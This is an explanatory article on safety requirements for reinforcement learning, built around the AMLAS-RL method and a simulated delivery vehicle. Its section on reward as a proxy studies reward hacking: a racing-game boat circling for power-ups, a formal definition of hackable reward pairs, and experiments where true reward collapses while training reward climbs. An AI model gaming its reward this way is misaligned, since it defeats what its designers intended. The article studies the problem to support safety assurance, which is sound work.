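# Outcome-Based Safety Requirements for Reinforcement Learning

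## Reinforcement learning, safety requirements and the example used throughout

An outcome-based safety requirement limits what happens while a system is operating, such as how often a vehicle collides or how long it stays in a dangerous area. Such requirements matter especially for reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, because there is usually no list of correct actions to check the program against. Engineers instead run the trained system many times, mostly in a simulator, and measure the outcomes.

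### Learning from answers and learning from consequences

In supervised learning, developers collect inputs, attach the correct answer (the label) to each, and adjust a model until its outputs agree with the labels. Software that finds people in photographs is one example. Someone first draws a box around every object in the training pictures and gives each box a class name, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains for vision systems. The developers then run the trained model on new labeled pictures and count its mistakes. Annotators can disagree about labels. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, gives the example of a person walking next to a bicycle, whom one annotator might label a pedestrian and another a cyclist. But once the team has settled such questions, every picture has an answer and every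 output is right or wrong.

Reinforcement learning suits problems where the goal is clear but how to reach it is not. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of chess, since nobody could write down the right move for every position. A program can still learn chess by playing games and shifting towards the moves that tended to come before wins. Nobody tells it the best move at any point, and the mistake that loses a game may come many moves before the end.

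The learner in such a problem is the *agent*, and whatever it interacts with is the *environment*. Time runs in discrete steps. At step t the agent observes the *state* of the environment, sₜ (in chess, the position on the board), and takes an *action*, aₜ (a move). The environment then passes to a new state, sₜ₊₁, and returns a number, the *reward* rₜ₊₁. A designer might set the reward at 1 for the move that wins the game and 0 for all others. The agent learns a *policy*, the rule that maps what the system observes to the action it takes. Formally a policy is a set of probabilities π(a | s), the chance of taking action a in state s, though it may also pick one action with certainty. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

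r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Expected" means the average over all the ways in which a run can unfold, given chance in the starting state, in the environment and in the policy itself. A single action does have a value in this scheme, but only a derived one: the expected total that follows if the agent takes that action now and keeps to its policy afterwards.

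Designers often want to discourage certain events, so they use a *cost*, a number the learner receives when one of those events happens. They can subtract the cost from the reward, or they can total it separately and train for the highest reward among policies whose total cost stays under a ceiling. The second approach, called a constrained Markov decision process, is common in "safe reinforcement learning", a label that researchers use loosely. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez found four meanings for it: consistent performance, respect for constraints, a reward that matches the true objective, and a means for people to intervene.

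An *episode* is one run from a starting situation to an end condition, such as a single game of chess. A *trial* is an episode run for testing. An agent may need a very large number of episodes to learn, and early in training it behaves more or less at random. Training a physical machine this way would be slow and possibly dangerous, so developers usually train in a simulator, a program that computes the next state from the current state and the chosen action. They also choose the *scenario distribution*, the rule by which the simulator draws its starting situations and disturbances. This distribution may not resemble the *operating domain*, the range of conditions in which the system has to work.

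### Hazards, requirements and safety cases

A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a car approaching an occupied pedestrian crossing without slowing down. In the usual process, as the National Academies describe it, engineers identify the hazards and their causes, estimate the likelihood and consequences of each, and develop mitigations. They then specify safety requirements, which the design must meet and testing must confirm. A *system safety requirement* states what the whole machine must do or avoid for the risk to stay acceptable. Engineers also assign each part of the machine a share of this task, called a *component requirement*.

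*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses the crossing as an example. When the car is 50 metres away, its object detector must find the pedestrians on or near the crossing and determine their positions correctly. This requirement would apply equally to a detector that programmers had written by hand. For a learned model, the engineers translate it into figures. In the example, the model must locate the relevant feature to within 5 pixels of its actual position and detect any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. These figures depend on the rest of the car, and may be less strict if a conventional sensor or a human driver provides a backup.

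*Verification* means showing that a component meets its stated requirements, while *validation* means showing that it serves its safety purpose. In the example above, a detector with an accuracy of 0.94 would pass verification but could still fail validation if six errors in a hundred were too many for a busy crossing. Hawkins and colleagues want verification to be independent of development and the verification data kept from the developers, who might otherwise fix the specific failures in that data without fixing the general weakness.

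The test results are the evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument must include an explanation of why those tests, under those conditions, support the claim. The claim holds only for the use and environment it names, so a safety case for a delivery robot in a warehouse would not cover the same robot on a pavement. Many regulators require a document of this kind, according to the Safety Critical Systems Club.

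### Precision, accuracy and outcomes

The 0.93 in the crossing example is a *model-precision measure*, which here means any score of how closely a model's outputs match known correct answers. Classification accuracy is one such score. Another is mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and true values, which suits models that output a quantity such as a distance.

"Precision" also has a narrower meaning in statistics, which is easy to confuse with the broad one. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 pictures, of which 100 contain a person, and raises 80 alarms, of which 76 are correct. Its precision in the narrow sense is the share of alarms that are correct, 76 out of 80, or 95%. Its recall is only 76%, because it missed 24 of the 100 pictures that contain a person. Its accuracy is 97.2%, because it correctly flagged 76 pictures and correctly passed over 896 empty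 ones. Precision, recall and accuracy are all model-precision measures in the broad sense, and computing any of them requires labels.

An *outcome measure* is a quantity that engineers compute from recorded runs, such as the share of missions that ended in a collision. To compute this share, they must define a collision, but they do not need to know what the vehicle should have done at each moment. An *outcome requirement* is the corresponding limit on what happens in operation, such as a maximum probability of collision per mission.

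### AMLAS and its adaptation to reinforcement learning

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building the safety case of a machine-learned component. It has six stages. In the first, safety assurance scoping, engineers decide which safety requirements apply to the component. Requirements assurance turns these into requirements that machine-learning developers can build to and test. In data management, the team specifies and gathers separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification. In model learning, developers produce candidate models and select one using the internal tests. Model verification checks the selected model independently, and model deployment covers integrating the component into the full system and testing the result. Each stage ends with a written piece of the safety argument, for which Hawkins and colleagues supply a template. If a stage fails,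 the team may have to return to an earlier one. The acceptable level of risk is an input to AMLAS and comes from domain experts or regulation.

*Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports applications of AMLAS in the healthcare, automotive and aerospace sectors. The UK's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), lists AMLAS among the guidance that applicants may consider when seeking certification for an aircraft system that uses machine learning.

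Hawkins and colleagues state that AMLAS focuses primarily on offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on a fixed body of labelled data before anyone uses it. They add that reinforcement learning "may also benefit", particularly from the parts on safety requirements and data management. Four years later, a York team that again included Hawkins published an adaptation, AMLAS-RL, in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the six stages but changes their contents where reinforcement learning differs, most clearly in data management. An agent generates its data by acting, so there is no fixed dataset to divide into three, and developers instead write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan.

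### The vehicle

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS-RL on a small simulated vehicle that delivers goods. The learned component is responsible only for driving the vehicle to a goal position, not for anything after arrival. The vehicle has two driven wheels, left and right, and steers by turning them at different speeds. At each timestep the controller sets a speed between −1 and 1 for each wheel, so the vehicle can also reverse or turn on the spot.

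The area contains one obstacle. A collision with it causes substantial damage and mission failure. There are also eight unsafe zones according to the description, although the notation, u₀ to u₈, allows for nine. Imrie and colleagues do not specify the danger in the zones, but mention radiation or magnetism that might damage the goods. Driving through a zone may do no immediate harm, but the vehicle should spend as little time inside as possible. In the simulation, the vehicle is in a zone when it is within 0.2 of the zone's position, and it has collided when it is within 0.1 of the obstacle's position.

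The vehicle begins with 250 units of energy and loses one unit per timestep, whether or not it moves. The energy supply therefore acts as a time limit for reaching the vehicle's destination.

The vehicle, the goal, the zones and the obstacle start each episode at random positions, and the distribution of these positions is the example's scenario distribution. The goal may be nearby across open ground in one episode and behind a cluster of zones in the next. The task runs in Safety-Gymnasium, a public collection of simulated environments for research on safe reinforcement learning.

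The vehicle has three sets of range sensors, one each for the goal, the unsafe zones and the obstacle. Each set has 16 sensors spaced 22.5 degrees apart in a full circle. The policy takes only the resulting 48 readings as input and outputs the two wheel speeds.

The policy is a neural network. Imrie and colleagues train it with deep deterministic policy gradient, which they chose because the readings and the wheel speeds are both continuous. The method uses two networks, a critic and an actor. The critic learns from experience to estimate the long-run value of an action in a given state. The actor is the policy, and training adjusts it towards actions for which the critic's estimate is high. The reward rises as the vehicle nears the goal and falls when it enters a zone or hits the obstacle, and the three safety requirements likewise concern arrival, time in the zones and collisions.

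The 48 readings serve as the reinforcement learning state, but they omit the remaining energy and the time the vehicle has already spent in unsafe zones. The actor is also a feed-forward network, which keeps no memory of earlier timesteps. Given the same readings, it therefore produces the same wheel speeds with 10 units of energy left as with 200, and it cannot respond to a long time in unsafe zones by taking a more careful route.

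## Why neither agreement with labels nor training reward can serve as the requirement

A reinforcement learning policy such as the vehicle's usually has no labels to score against, and its total reward can rise while the vehicle becomes more dangerous. Developers already use label scores to track supervised learning and total reward to track reinforcement learning, so either would be a convenient safety requirement. AMLAS does use label scores as requirements for supervised models.

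### From a safety need to a score

In AMLAS, a label score translates a safety need into something developers can test. Hawkins and colleagues explain that engineers generally cannot measure risk directly from a model. A pedestrian detector draws boxes on pictures, and engineers cannot count injuries by testing it on pictures alone. They therefore base the detector's requirements on what the rest of the car needs. In the crossing example, they first turn the need to find pedestrians in their correct positions into a rule that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. They then refine this rule into the 5-pixel limit and the accuracy of 0.93. They also add robustness requirements. For example, the detector must identify a person in any pose and work in all the lighting conditions in which the car will drive.

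The translation loses information about harm. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than misreading it as 70 mph, as Hawkins and colleagues point out. Yet two classifiers that each misread 20 signs in 1,000 both have an accuracy of 98%, even if one makes only the milder error and the other only the dangerous one. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying heavily on a single measure tends to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria and still behave in unintended ways. The score also depends on how the labels were produced. In a medical study they cite, the same model made 30% fewer errors when three retinal specialists settled their disagreements over the labels than when the labels came from a majority vote of the same three.

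So engineers need a reason to believe that a figure such as 0.93 is good enough. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the usual methods are expert review and simulation. In a simulation, engineers build a system that meets the proposed requirement and observe the outcomes over a set of operational scenarios. They can therefore use outcomes to justify the figure even for a supervised model. Once they have done so, they can test each new version of the detector on stored pictures without running the car, which is the practical advantage of a label score.

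### Why driving has no list of correct answers

To do the same for the vehicle, engineers would need the correct pair of wheel speeds for every possible set of 48 sensor readings, which nobody has. Imrie and colleagues note that the people involved usually do not know how states and actions relate, and that the agent has to find out. They conclude that engineers should analyse the sequence of steps, because it is hard to say what "safe" means for one action in one state.

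One way round this is to treat an expert driver's wheel speeds as the correct answers, but an unsafe policy can then score better than a safe one, because there is often more than one good action. Suppose the obstacle is straight ahead, and the expert passes it on the left half of the time and on the right the other half. To go left, the expert sets the left wheel to 0.5 and the right wheel to 1. To go right, the expert swaps these speeds. A policy that always goes left is safe here. It matches the expert exactly in half of the cases and is off by 0.5 on each wheel in the others, so its mean squared error is 0.125. A policy that sets both wheels to 0.75 drives straight into the obstacle, but it is off by only 0.25 on each wheel in every case, so its mean squared error is 0.0625, half that of the safe policy.

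The effect of an action also depends on what the vehicle does next. A vehicle that is still a metre from the obstacle can safely drive towards it for another timestep if it turns later. If it never turns, it collides, even though no single timestep is obviously the wrong one. Steering left and steering right are each acceptable, but switching between them at every timestep keeps the vehicle on course for the obstacle.

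Even where there is one best action in every state, a high rate of agreement can mean very little over a whole mission. Take a policy that agrees with the expert at 99% of timesteps. The vehicle's energy lasts for 250 timesteps. If disagreements are independent of each other, the share of full-length episodes without any disagreement is

0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. To get 90% of such episodes free of disagreement, the policy would have to agree with the expert at about 99.96% of timesteps.

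Disagreements are unlikely to be independent, because a vehicle that goes off course stays in unfamiliar surroundings for some time, and this makes the 99% figure even less informative. Average agreement would be 99% if the policy disagreed with the expert throughout one episode in a hundred and never in the rest, but also if it disagreed two or three times in every episode. In the first case, 99% of episodes would be free of disagreement, and in the second, none would be. Neither the average nor the share of episodes without disagreement shows whether a disagreement did any harm, since the vehicle may have gone round the other side of the obstacle.

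### How much a small disagreement can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors compound when a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. The policy's actions determine which states it meets next, so one wrong turn can take the vehicle to a place where the expert never drove. The policy has no example to copy there and may well go wrong again.

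Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result in exact form. Let an episode last T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Let ε be the probability that the learned policy π disagrees with the expert policy π\*, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then the expected total costs C satisfy

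C(π) ≤ C(π\*) + T²ε

The square arises because the first mistake can occur at any of the T steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and can spoil up to T steps of the episode.

Suppose the vehicle's cost is 1 for each timestep in an unsafe zone. With T = 250 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows 625 extra timesteps in the zones, which is more than the whole episode. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) caps the bound at the length of the episode. 99% agreement therefore guarantees nothing about this cost. To guarantee at most 10 extra timesteps on average, the policy would need to agree with the expert in 99.984% of the states the expert visits.

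This is a worst case, but real examples of it exist on paper. Ross and colleagues cite one by Kääriäinen (2006), in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time and uses the previous item as an input. During training the model receives the correct previous item, and it errs with probability ε. In use it receives its own previous output, and the expected number of mistakes over T items becomes

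T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / 4ε + 1/2

With an error rate of 1% and 250 items, this comes to about 101 mistakes, so a model that was 99% accurate in training would get about 40% of the sequence wrong.

The bound on the extra cost is much lower if the system can recover. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that a single disagreement can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can get back on track within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. With u = 2 and the other figures unchanged, the extra cost is at most 5. Here, however, ε is the disagreement in the states that the learned policy itself visits, so the developers have to run the policy to measure it. Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger, does this repeatedly. In each round, the policy drives, the expert supplies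 the right action for each state it reached, and the developers retrain the policy on all the data so far. The value of u also depends on the consequences of actions. Straying into an unsafe zone may delay the vehicle by a few timesteps, while a collision ends the mission and leaves no chance to recover, but the labels don't contain this information.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later found, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that growth with the square of episode length can be avoided. They analysed copying with a different training objective, the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. The number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to episode length if the learner can choose the expert's policy, the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner uses one policy throughout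 the episode. If the total reward per episode also stays within a fixed range, the number need not grow at all. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the copied policy worse.

That helps developers who want to train by imitation, but it does not make per-step agreement a better requirement, because the improved guarantee comes from the training objective and the number of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues use an environment with three states to confirm that the older bound on performance loss, given a measured rate of disagreement, cannot be tightened in general. An assessor who knows only that a policy agrees with the expert 99% of the time still faces the problem that Ross and Bagnell described.

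### Reward as a stand-in for what engineers want

The simulator computes reward from what happens in the run, without needing labels, so reward closely resembles an outcome measure. But a designer has to write the reward in terms that a program can evaluate, and those terms may leave out part of what the designer meant.

Safety engineers know this problem from ordinary software, where a check may work in the situations its designers thought of but fail in others. Rob Ashmore's *The importance of intent* (University of York, 2019) gives the example of a rule that thrust reversers should be available only while the aircraft is on the ground. Software cannot detect "on the ground" directly, so engineers might require signals from weight switches on both main undercarriage struts, but this fails if a switch breaks. They could instead accept one switch together with a spinning wheel, but on a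 wet runway the wheels may aquaplane and not spin.

A reward function has the same weakness, and training aggravates it, because training is a search for whatever earns the most reward. In a well-known example, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put forward what they describe as its first formal definition. It compares two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, where R₁ might be the reward used in training and R₂ the true one, which fully captures what the designers want. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π under each. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

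J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A training reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the training reward and lowers the true one. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans a house. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, at 1 each. If the robot receives a reward only for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable because no choice that earns the robot more reward leaves the owner worse off, even though the robot may ignore the kitchen. If it receives a reward only for the attic, the pair is hackable. Cleaning only the attic then earns 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would prefer the latter.

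By their main theorem, if the set includes all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only in two uninteresting cases: both rank all policies in the same order, or one gives every policy the same value. To see why, consider a policy's visit counts, the (discounted) number of times it is expected to take each action in each state. Its expected reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. If we treat the visit counts as coordinates, each policy is a point in space, and each reward function has a direction in which expected reward increases fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small step from a point inside the space will raise expected reward under one function and lower it under the other. The same holds if we consider only policies that come close to the maximum training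 reward, because that region also has room for such a step.

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, which excludes the vehicle with its continuous readings and wheel speeds. They also concede that their definition may be too strict, since a single pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, even if training would never come across them. They write that, with some care, designers have so far usually avoided reward hacking in practice. In earlier experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), hacking appeared in five of nine settings with deliberately imperfect rewards. In some experiments, the training reward and the true reward rose together for a while, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the training reward kept climbing. Good behaviour halfway through training is therefore weak evidence about the final policy.

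*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and considers only training rewards that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Such a reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. This definition is closer to how engineers think about acceptance, because it sets a level below which behaviour counts as bad. But under both definitions, engineers can find out whether a policy has hacked its reward only by measuring something other than that reward. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to obtain a policy in a safe and controlled setting, and validating the policy before deployment.

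### The vehicle's reward

The reward that Imrie and colleagues give for the vehicle is short enough to check by hand. With Dₜ as the distance to the goal at timestep t, it reads

Rₜ = rₜ − cₜ

rₜ = (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ)β

cₜ = −0.1 in an unsafe zone, or −10 on hitting the obstacle

Imrie and colleagues call β a discount factor, although in this equation it only scales the reward for progress, rₜ. They intend the other part, cₜ, as a penalty.

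As printed, the cost term is a bonus, because subtracting costs that are already negative adds to the total. The vehicle gains 10 for a collision and 0.1 for each timestep in an unsafe zone. Training episodes last up to 500 timesteps, so a vehicle that parked in an unsafe zone for a full-length episode would collect 50 before any discounting.

This is probably an error in the printed equation, not in the training program. Imrie and colleagues describe the term as a penalty, and the vehicle they trained hit the obstacle in fewer than one trial in ten, which would be odd for a policy that earned 10 for each collision. If the error had been in the program, the total reward would still have risen during training, as it does when training goes well, so the developers could not have seen the fault from the reward curve. A count of collisions would have exposed it, because the count depends on the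 positions of the vehicle and the obstacle, not on the reward.

Even with the sign corrected, the reward is still not a safety requirement. Without discounting, the progress terms add up to β times the difference between the vehicle's initial and final distances from the goal, regardless of route. Because there is no bonus for arriving, a vehicle that stops just short of the goal receives almost the full reward for progress but fails its mission. The reward also leaves out the vehicle's remaining energy and the safety requirement that it spend at most 20 timesteps in unsafe zones. The twenty-first timestep there reduces the reward by 0.1, the same as the first.

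The reward also adds the penalties together, so the policy can trade one danger for another. One collision carries the same penalty as 100 timesteps in a zone. A cautious policy might collide in 5% of missions and spend an average of 18 timesteps in the zones, for an expected penalty of 0.05 × 10 + 18 × 0.1 = 2.3. A bolder policy might collide in 12% of missions but average only 5 timesteps in the zones, for an expected penalty of 0.12 × 10 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.7. If both make the same progress, the bolder policy earns more reward, even though it breaks a limit of one collision in ten missions. If R₂ consists only of a reward of −1 for each collision, these two policies meet Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable pair.

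Raising the collision penalty from 10 to 100 makes the cautious policy score better, with an expected penalty of 6.8 against 12.5, but it can also discourage the vehicle from driving at all. A 5% chance of a collision now carries an expected penalty of 5. If the reward for driving to the goal is less than that, the vehicle maximizes its reward by staying where it is until its energy runs out, and it fails the requirement to arrive. A penalty between 10 and 100 may produce acceptable driving, but the developers can find it only by training a policy at each value they try and counting arrivals and collisions, so they need the outcome measures anyway.

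Developers also need outcome-based requirements to choose between candidate models. AMLAS-RL permits them to train several models with different reward functions, and a total reward of 12 under one function can't be meaningfully compared with a total of 9 under another. Developers can instead compare the share of missions that end in a collision, which means the same thing for every candidate.

Outcome measures can miss the designers' intent too. Imrie and colleagues mention a vehicle that has learned always to drive in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods. Such a vehicle might arrive on time, avoid the zones and never hit anything, and so meet all three of the example's requirements. Only someone who watched the runs or thought of the problem beforehand would object. The outcome measure does have the advantage that the agent is not trained to maximise it.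 This advantage shrinks if the developers keep adjusting the model until the measure comes out right, which is one reason to withhold the verification plan from them, as AMLAS-RL does.

### Ceilings on cost

A constrained Markov decision process replaces the price with a ceiling on each cost. In the most common form the ceiling d applies to the expected total:

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Constrained reinforcement learning removes the trade-off in the example above, because time saved in the zones cannot make up for a collision rate over the limit. It also lets a designer copy a figure from the safety requirement directly into the training problem. Skalse and colleagues list it among the possible alternatives to plain reward maximisation.

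The limit, however, applies to an average over episodes. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez illustrate limits on total cost with an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery is empty. Suppose the battery holds 40 kilowatt-hours, and the car uses 28 on nine journeys out of ten and 48 on the tenth. Average use is 30, which is under the limit, but the car still strands its passengers on one journey in ten. If we know only that consumption averages 30 and is never negative, the share of journeys that need 40 or more could be as high as 30/40, or 75% (Markov's inequality). Similarly, the vehicle's average time in unsafe zones can be within the limit even if it spends much longer there on a particular mission.

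Collisions are an exception. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the total cost of an episode is either 0 or 1, and its average is the probability of a collision. But this holds only without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at timestep 200 adds only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, to the total. A policy whose collisions mostly happen late could stay under a ceiling of 0.1 while colliding in far more than a tenth of its episodes.

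Designers can write other kinds of limit. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe a probabilistic form, which limits the chance that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold η:

P(c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … > η) ≤ d

They also describe instantaneous limits, which apply at each timestep. Some are simple formulas that a program can check, such as a maximum speed, and no one needs to know the best action to use them. When the system is too complex for an exact formula, the developers have to train another model to judge whether an action is acceptable in a given state, and that model can also be wrong.

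A probabilistic ceiling can have the same form as an outcome requirement, but it is an instruction to the learner, and training may still produce a policy that violates it. Training episodes may also differ from missions. Imrie and colleagues let episodes run for up to 500 timesteps to encourage exploration, although the vehicle has only enough energy for 250, so a total cost per training episode would include driving that no real mission contains.

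### Outcome measures for perception, and label scores inside reinforcement learning

Perception models can be judged by outcomes as well as by agreement with labels. Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an object detector partly on what happened to the car. The detector passes its boxes to a conventional controller, which sets the car's acceleration in CARLA, a driving simulator. The run is then scored against four rules, with higher scores for worse violations. The score for a collision is the square of the car's speed at impact. The other rules cover driving too close to an obstacle, braking without need and failing to make progress when the road is clear.

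Fan and colleagues took a detector already trained on labelled pictures and continued its training in three ways: with a reward for correct boxes, a reward based on the rule violations, and a mixture of the two. They tested the resulting detectors on a different map, in clear weather and in fog, although the further training had used only clear weather. They also measured accuracy separately for objects ahead in the car's own lane, which are the ones counted in the violation scores, and for all other objects.

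| Training reward | Violations, clear | Violations, fog | Accuracy in own lane, fog | Accuracy elsewhere, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct boxes only | 105.61 | 479.31 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Rule violations only | 76.46 | 129.37 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Mixture | 102.28 | 164.04 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Training on the violations produced the lowest violation totals in both kinds of weather. The last two rows show that in fog, the detector trained on the mixture was more accurate for both groups of objects, but its car broke the rules more. Engineers who chose between these two detectors by accuracy would have picked the one with the worse outcomes.

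The experiment is small, and Fan and colleagues report the totals without any margin of error, so the order of the last two rows might change in a repeat. The totals also add squared speeds to distances, so they are hard to interpret as an amount of risk. The method still uses labels. When a wrong box led to a violation, the training procedure replaced it with the correct one from the simulator, and the violation score determined how strongly to push the detector towards the correction. The method also assumes that the controller would break no rules if the detector were perfect. Without this assumption, a violation might be the controller's fault, and the score would be a poor measure of the detector. An outcome measure can therefore suit a perception model when the rest of the system is fixed and engineers have good reason to trust it.

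Label scores remain useful inside a system that learns by reinforcement. The policy in the vehicle example receives its distance readings from the simulator, but a physical vehicle might have to estimate distances from camera images. Engineers could then score each estimate against the measured distance. They could do the same for a component that estimates the vehicle's position or speed. If the vehicle starts to collide more often, these scores can help engineers find out whether the fault is in the driving policy or in the information it receives.

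The simulator itself may be a learned model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action. Recordings of what the real vehicle did next also provide correct answers for these predictions. Imrie and colleagues require any simulator used in training to replicate real-world dynamics, and its prediction error is a natural test of this. But each prediction affects the next over an episode, as a copied policy's actions do, so small errors can add up. If a simulator misplaces the vehicle by 1 millimetre per timestep, always in the same direction, the error after 250 timesteps is 25 centimetres. The vehicle collides when it comes within 10 centimetres of the obstacle's position, so a simulator with a tiny error per step could still predict collisions incorrectly. Its developers would have to compare whole simulated runs, as well as single steps, with recordings.

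## Turning a hazard into a requirement on outcomes

An outcome requirement names an event and sets a limit on it. The event comes from hazard analysis. The limit depends on how much harm people will tolerate and how much of that harm engineers allot to the learned component. Engineers must then word the requirement so that two testers who look at the same recorded runs reach the same verdict.

### From the vehicle's hazards to SR1, SR2 and SR3

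Imrie and colleagues analysed the delivery vehicle with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team takes each function of a design and asks what would follow if it happened too much, too little, too late or not at all. They found that the goods are at substantial risk once the vehicle has spent a total of around 20 timesteps or more in unsafe zones. After a failed mission, operators can recover a vehicle that has merely broken down, but recovering one damaged in a collision puts them at risk. This is the only harm to people that the example mentions.

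The mission itself adds a minimum success rate of 60%. Imrie and colleagues combine all this into three safety requirements:

- **SR1**: with a probability of 0.6 or more, the vehicle reaches the destination area with energy left.
- **SR2**: the vehicle must not be in an unsafe zone for more than 20 timesteps.
- **SR3**: in the original wording, it "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1".

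All three are outcome requirements, which a tester can judge from a recording of the vehicle's position and energy.

SR1 comes from the purpose of the mission, not from the HAZOP. It is needed because a vehicle that never moves satisfies SR2 and SR3, as long as it does not start inside a zone. Hawkins and colleagues argue more generally that requirements should reduce harm while keeping overall performance acceptable, since otherwise the system is safe but unfit for its purpose. Late or missing deliveries can also be hazards themselves, for example if the goods are blood for a hospital.

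### Where the numbers come from

Hawkins and colleagues list the usual sources of criteria for acceptable risk. Engineers can require the new system to do as well as an existing one, or better by some margin. They can adopt a figure from a safety standard. They can also ask people who know the setting, such as users, human controllers and domain experts, who may draw on physics, the law or earlier failures.

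Often the existing system is a person. Hawkins and colleagues would set the acceptable rates of correct and false alarms for a program that looks for cancer in X-ray images by considering how well human experts do the same task and how closely someone checks the program's output. Most safety targets for self-driving vehicles are also based on human benchmarks, according to NVIDIA, which sells computers and software for these vehicles.

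The standard applied to humans may be unwritten. Society lets a driver or a doctor judge how much risk is tolerable in each case, and holds that person to account. Hawkins and colleagues point out that when a learned component takes over the decision, experts and developers will probably have to interpret the thresholds for tolerable risk at the design stage, usually over several rounds of discussion.

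In the vehicle example, the 20 timesteps come from the HAZOP, and Imrie and colleagues attribute the 60% to domain knowledge. They give no derivation for the 0.1, only a reason for limiting collisions, which is the risk to operators. That reason could yield a figure. Suppose that one retrieval of a damaged vehicle in 1,000 injures an operator, and that the company will tolerate one such injury in 100,000 missions. If every collision leads to a retrieval, the highest acceptable probability of a collision per mission is

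(1/100,000) ÷ (1/1,000) = 0.01

which is a tenth of the limit in SR3. To justify 0.1, the company would have to make retrieval ten times safer or accept ten times as many injuries.

Imrie and colleagues chose the 60% figure for a demonstration on a simulated vehicle, not as a safety target, and they name no existing vehicle, standard or customer behind it. Together with SR3, it permits a vehicle that arrives on 60% of its missions, hits the obstacle on 10% and runs out of energy on the other 30%, so someone would have to fetch it after four missions in ten. Raising the figure would not necessarily make the vehicle safer, because a policy can arrive more often by driving closer to the obstacle.

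### How much of the requirement belongs to the policy

Once the tolerable level is set, engineers decide what the learned component must do. In AMLAS, they first state this requirement without referring to any technology or metric. If they rely on a human supervisor as a backup, Hawkins and colleagues want them to allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output. The engineers then turn the requirement into figures the model must meet, such as the pedestrian detector's 0.93.

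AMLAS-RL's main claim at this stage is that reinforcement learning needs less of this translation. A policy acts on the world directly, so its requirements overlap with those of the whole system. Imrie and colleagues argue that this overlap grows with the policy's control over the system, and they contrast a car that a policy drives entirely with one that it only steers. Their own vehicle is of the first kind, so they call the overlap "absolute" and pass SR1 to SR3 to the developers unchanged. They add a note that SR2 and SR3, unlike SR1, conflict with the aim of reaching the goal, so that the developers know which trade-offs to expect when they design the reward.

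The reason for the claim is easiest to see when the policy has less control. Suppose that the policy only steers the vehicle, while a conventional program sets the speed and brakes for obstacles. A collision now takes two things: the policy steers at the obstacle, and the brakes do not stop the vehicle in time. Let a be the share of missions on which the policy steers at the obstacle from far enough away for the brakes to work, and b the share on which it does so from too close. If the brakes stop the vehicle in 80% of the first group and in none of the second, then

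P(collision) = 0.2a + b

and SR3 requires this to be at most 0.1. The engineers could allow the policy a = 0.25 and b = 0.05, or a = 0.5 and b = 0. They also have to give the braking program a requirement of its own, to stop the vehicle at least 80% of the time when it has room. If a cheaper set of brakes later manages only 60%, the first of these policies collides on 15% of missions, although nothing about the policy has changed.

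The policy's share in this example is still a requirement on what happens during a run, but it concerns late and early steering errors instead of collisions. Engineers can set it only if they know how good the brakes are. They could instead test the policy and the brakes together and count collisions, which is simpler, but a passing result then applies only to that combination.

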